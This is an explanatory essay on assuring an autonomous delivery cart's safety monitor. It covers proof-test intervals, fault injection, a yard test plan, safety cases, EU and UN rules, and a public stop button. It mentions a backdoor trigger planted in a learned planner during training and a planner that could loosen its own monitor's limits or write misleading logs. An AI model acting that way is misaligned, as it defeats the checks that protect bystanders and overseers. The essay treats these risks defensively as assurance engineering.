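| Test interval | Chance that the monitor is dead when needed | Average number of dead monitors among 1,000 carts | Band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A year | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 9 | SIL 2 |
| A month | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.7 | SIL 3 |
| A day | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 | SIL 4 |

The bands are the *safety integrity levels* (SILs) of IEC 61508. A SIL 1 function fails between one in 10 and one in 100 of the times it has to act, and each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4. A calculated failure rate within a band isn't enough to qualify for that level, because the standard also sets requirements for the hardware's structure and for how engineers develop the software. A daily test doesn't help meet either requirement.

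This scale is also meant for functions that have to act no more than once a year. The cart's planner fails dangerously once per 1,000 working hours, so the monitor has to act about three times a year. For functions needed this often, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour, and the monitor's rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour is only SIL 1. More frequent proof tests would not change that rate for a single-channel monitor, though automatic self-checks or a second channel could. An assessor who sees "SIL 3" in a sales brochure should ask which scale the manufacturer used.

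The tests are worth doing, whatever the label. Monitors that have stopped working would raise the share of dangers that get through from 1% to about 1.9% with yearly tests, but only to 1.07% with monthly tests.

The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. Suppose a monthly test finds 90% of them, and the other 10% stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years. The chance of a dead monitor is then

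0.9 × 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 87,600 / 2 = 9.4 × 10⁻³

which is slightly worse than a perfect test once a year. Almost all of it comes from the faults that the test can't find. Before asking for more frequent tests, then, an assessor should ask what the present test leaves out. A test that checks the sensor and the relay but never closes the brakes leaves out quite a lot.

A test can also easily check the wrong component. If a technician puts a foam dummy in front of the cart and the cart stops, the planner may have braked before the monitor had to. The test should replace the planner's commands with a command to drive at the dummy. The depot could run this test automatically at the gate each morning, at low speed, and hold back any cart that fails.

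Every trip on the road, even a false one, is also a partial proof test. At 576 false trips a day, each cart gets one about every 14 working hours. If the designers reduce them to eight a day, the interval grows to 1,000 hours. Fewer false trips are still better, but they make the morning test more important.

### Eight tests of independence and isolation

A proof test shows that the monitor works under normal conditions. The assessor also needs to know whether it works when something else has gone wrong, and the direct way to find out is to cause faults deliberately in a closed yard.

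| Test | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- |
| Cut the planner's power at full speed | The motors keep driving, or the monitor's reports stop as well |
| Freeze the planner while the cart is driving at a dummy | The dummy is less than 3.9 metres away and the brakes have not received a command |
| Flood the wiring that the cart's computers share with messages | The brakes take longer than 0.3 seconds to close |
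| Feed in impossible commands, such as 300 m/s or a speed that isn't a number | The motors obey, or the monitor crashes |
| Remove the network halfway across a mock road | The cart stops in the road, or the monitor trips later than before |
| Send the monitor an unsigned program, an outdated signed one and a trip distance of zero | The monitor accepts any of them |
| Trigger a stop at full speed with a full load on wet leaves | The cart needs more than 3.9 metres |
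| Cut the power while a new planner is loading | The cart drives with half a planner, or the count of restarts goes back to zero |

The attempted changes test tamper isolation, and most of the other tests check for shared causes of failure. Some faults will show up only when conditions combine. A crowded scene can fill the shared wiring with messages just as a loaded cart has to stop, so the assessor should run the flooding test and the full-load stop together at least once.

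The assessor should measure the results with outside instruments, such as a camera beside the track, because the cart's own wheel sensors can miss a skid. A change to the cart, such as new brake pads, a heavier cargo box or a different motor drive, is a reason to repeat the tests it could affect.

### What fault injection can measure

*Fault injection* means causing faults on purpose, usually in large numbers, and recording what the device does. It would be most useful here for estimating β, the fraction of dangerous planner failures that also disable the monitor. The earlier calculations assumed values for β, such as 5% and 1%.

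If engineers inject 300 randomly chosen planner faults and the monitor survives them all, they can be 95% confident that β, the fraction of planner faults that also disable the monitor, is below 1%. If β were 1%, the monitor would survive all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing that β is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 faults, which an automated rig could inject in 50 hours at one a minute. If one fault out of 300 disables the monitor, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, but the engineers then have a specific defect to fix, which is probably more useful than the estimate.

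The confidence extends only to the kinds of fault on the list, and engineers will probably leave out whatever they overlooked in the requirements.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes a possible test rig for a warehouse robot with an arm. The robot's real controller runs in a simulated warehouse, while a real gripper handles a load inside a guarded cell. The experimenter varies where objects lie and injects delays. Instruments record the contact force and the time of each command, and a safety relay trips if the force leaves the permitted range. The engineers file the results with the controller's version and the gripper's calibration. Without the calibration file, an otherwise complete record of forces could be useless as evidence. Even a perfect record would not cover contact with a person, which the rig doesn't represent, or combinations of delays that nobody tried.

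Engineers call this arrangement *hardware in the loop*. It tests real code, devices and timing, which a pure simulation can get wrong. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that passes many simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact in reality, because the simulated gripper was too ideal and the simulated clock too regular. An untested object might also trigger harmful behaviour that someone had planted in the learned model during training. Tests of the planner could easily miss that trigger, but engineers can test the monitor without finding it, as long as they include the worst commands that any planner could send.

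Singh and colleagues' main rule is that a claim about a deployed device can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. Suppose the cart's makers have run a million simulated stops and injected 3,000 faults, but took the braking figure for wet leaves from a supplier's data sheet. The claim that the cart stops within 3.9 metres on wet leaves is then only as reliable as the data sheet. A day of braking tests on that surface would strengthen the claim more than another million simulations. They also warn that attackers can corrupt the test equipment or its records, so the assessor shouldn't rely on logs that the planner could have written.

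### The safety case

Test results don't explain by themselves why a device is safe enough. The document that does this is a *safety case*, which the law firm Sidley describes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. It divides one large claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that somebody can check. For the cart, the smaller claims might be these:

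| Claim | Main evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each safe state is safe for one cart and for the whole fleet | The hazard list, and a trial in which many carts stop at once | Stopped carts block the way to a fire exit |
| The monitor detects dangers and trips in time | A proof, staged dangers and measured stopping distances | A dummy of a child that the sensor misses |
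| Planner faults leave the monitor working | Fault injection | One fault that stops both |
| Nobody can loosen the monitor's limits without authority | Analysis of its code, and attempted changes | One forged message that it accepts |
| The monitor is working today | Records of the morning tests | A depot that skips them |
| Staff leave the monitor on | Records of overrides | A district where staff use the key every day |
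| A repaired cart moves only when it is fit to | Interrupted repairs | A failed brake test that doesn't keep the cart parked |

The proof of the second claim has a standard form. In the rule that Slagel and colleagues use for drones, engineers have to show three things. First, the device starts in a safe condition. Second, while the primary controller is in charge and the monitor checks often enough, the device stays safe, and whenever the check fails, the device is in a condition that the fallback controller can handle. Third, starting from any such condition, the fallback controller keeps the device safe for as long as it runs.

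An assessor can measure whether the monitor checks often enough. In an example of one drone following another, the proof holds only if the time between checks is at most (*V*max − *V*min)/*A*, where *V*max and *V*min are the drones' highest and lowest speeds and *A* is the follower's braking. With speeds between 5 and 15 m/s and braking of 5 m/s², the limit is two seconds. If the monitor's computer ever takes three seconds between checks, perhaps because it is busy, the proof no longer applies to that drone.

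A safety case can also be complete and still show that the device isn't fit for use. Take the cart with β at the 1% that 300 injected faults would support, a monitor that misses 1% of dangers, and monthly proof tests. With a dangerous planner failure every 1,000 hours, the rate of harm is

10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0107) ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

or one harmful collision about every six days across the fleet. The cart could pass all eight tests in the yard and an assessor should still refuse it.

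Most of the improvement has to come from the planner, because a monitor reduces the harm from a poor planner only by a limited factor, and a large fleet drives enough hours that harmful collisions could still be frequent. If the planner failed dangerously only once in 100,000 hours, β were 0.1%, and missed detections and dead monitors together let through 0.2% of dangers, the fleet would have a harmful collision about once in 11 years. To support each of those figures with 95% confidence, the designers would need about 300,000 hours of driving without a dangerous choice, 3,000 injected faults and 1,500 staged dangers, all without a failure. The fleet could collect the driving hours in 38 days by running the new planner in shadow mode.

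### What standards and laws now require

**Drones and industrial robots.** ASTM F3269, from an American standards body, describes how a monitor and a fallback can keep an aircraft with unverified functions within safe limits. It is voluntary unless an aviation authority accepts it as a way to meet a legal requirement. ISO 10218:2025, the standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robots and one for the workplaces that use them. It states its requirements for safety functions more explicitly than the previous edition did, and adds cybersecurity where a breach could affect safety. It is also voluntary, and it doesn't cover a cart on a public pavement.

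The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, is law and probably covers the cart. Its safety requirements prohibit changes to a machine's safety settings that could create a hazard, whether the machine or its operators make them, and even while the machine is learning. A planner that could shorten its own monitor's trip distance would break that rule.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, as an official Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, says older guides give 14 January because they predate a correction. Manufacturers have asked for more time on the regulation's security provisions. In CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), industry groups argue that people may interpret some requirements differently because these must fit with other new laws. IBF Solutions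 adds that the technical standard on protecting machines against corruption is late, and that industry wants the provisions delayed until 11 December 2027. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 without that delay, so manufacturers should plan for January 2027.

The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that the Act never defines a safe state or explains how a system should reach one. The Act mentions fail-safe plans only as something that robust systems "may" include. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

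These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI in sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that this keeps the protection but moves it to another law.

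For the cart's maker, this means that general machinery rules may apply without the AI-specific ones for about a year and a half from January 2027. The move may also drop the AI Act's requirement that a company using a high-risk system suspend it if the company has reason to think the system presents a risk. The provisions that the Commission has to carry over cover the system's design and the manufacturer's monitoring after sale, but not this duty of the user. Assessors can fill the gap by asking a fleet's owner who would take the carts off the pavement, and on what evidence.

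**Driverless vehicles.** On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of a Global Technical Regulation and the parallel UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives a start date of January 2027, while Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives an expected start about a month after adoption. Each date may belong to a different text.

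The rules require automated systems to drive at least as well as a competent human. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case, and keep monitoring and reporting after sale. A late amendment also requires them to describe how the system responds to failures, including by fallback operation, redundancy and diversity of systems (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs).

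According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This is sensible because the systems differ so much and developers would soon train for a fixed test. But how well the rules protect people then depends on how well assessors review the safety case. An authority with few engineers may find it hard to reject a long, well-written one, even if its weakest evidence is only a data sheet.

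### A stop control that anyone can use

The Machinery Regulation generally requires machines to have an emergency stop that people can easily see and quickly reach, so the cart will probably need one anyway. Perez proposes that providers of physical equipment controlled by an AI agent be required to fit a clearly marked manual control for bystanders, which anyone present could use to start a safe stop without a password or technical knowledge.

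The proposal draws partly on a study of 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI, which two language models coded independently. In about 80% of them, nothing stopped the system. Among the incidents of physical harm where a stop was possible but absent, 51 lacked the technology to stop the system and 13 lacked someone with the legal authority to do so. This gives some support for requiring hardware, but only 24 of the 51 involved vehicles or robots, and 18 involved chatbots, where a button on a machine would not have helped. The database also includes only reported incidents, and successful stops seldom make the news.

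Anyone can also misuse such a control. Perez accepts that an unwarranted stop can injure people on an escalator, and notes that on railways it is an offence to activate an emergency system without reasonable cause. For the cart fleet, suppose pranksters press each cart's button once a week. If every press needs a 15-minute visit, the visits would take 250 working hours a week. At the earlier assumption of one cyclist collision per 1,000 needless stops, the presses would also cause about one collision a week. The real figures should be lower, because it is hard to reach a button on a cart moving at jogging pace.

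The owner can limit the disruption by letting a remote operator release the cart once its sensors show that nobody is underneath. Pranksters can already stop the cart by standing in front of it, so the button adds less opportunity for mischief than it might seem. A button that passers-by can use therefore looks worthwhile for the cart. On devices that can't safely halt at once, the button would have to start a move to the nearest safe state. Perez's wording allows this because it specifies a safe stop rather than a power cut.

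A stop button also helps only if people press it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. An assessor could therefore add a ninth test to the eight in the yard, by trapping a dummy under the cart's wheel and timing how long passers-by who know nothing about the cart take to press the button.
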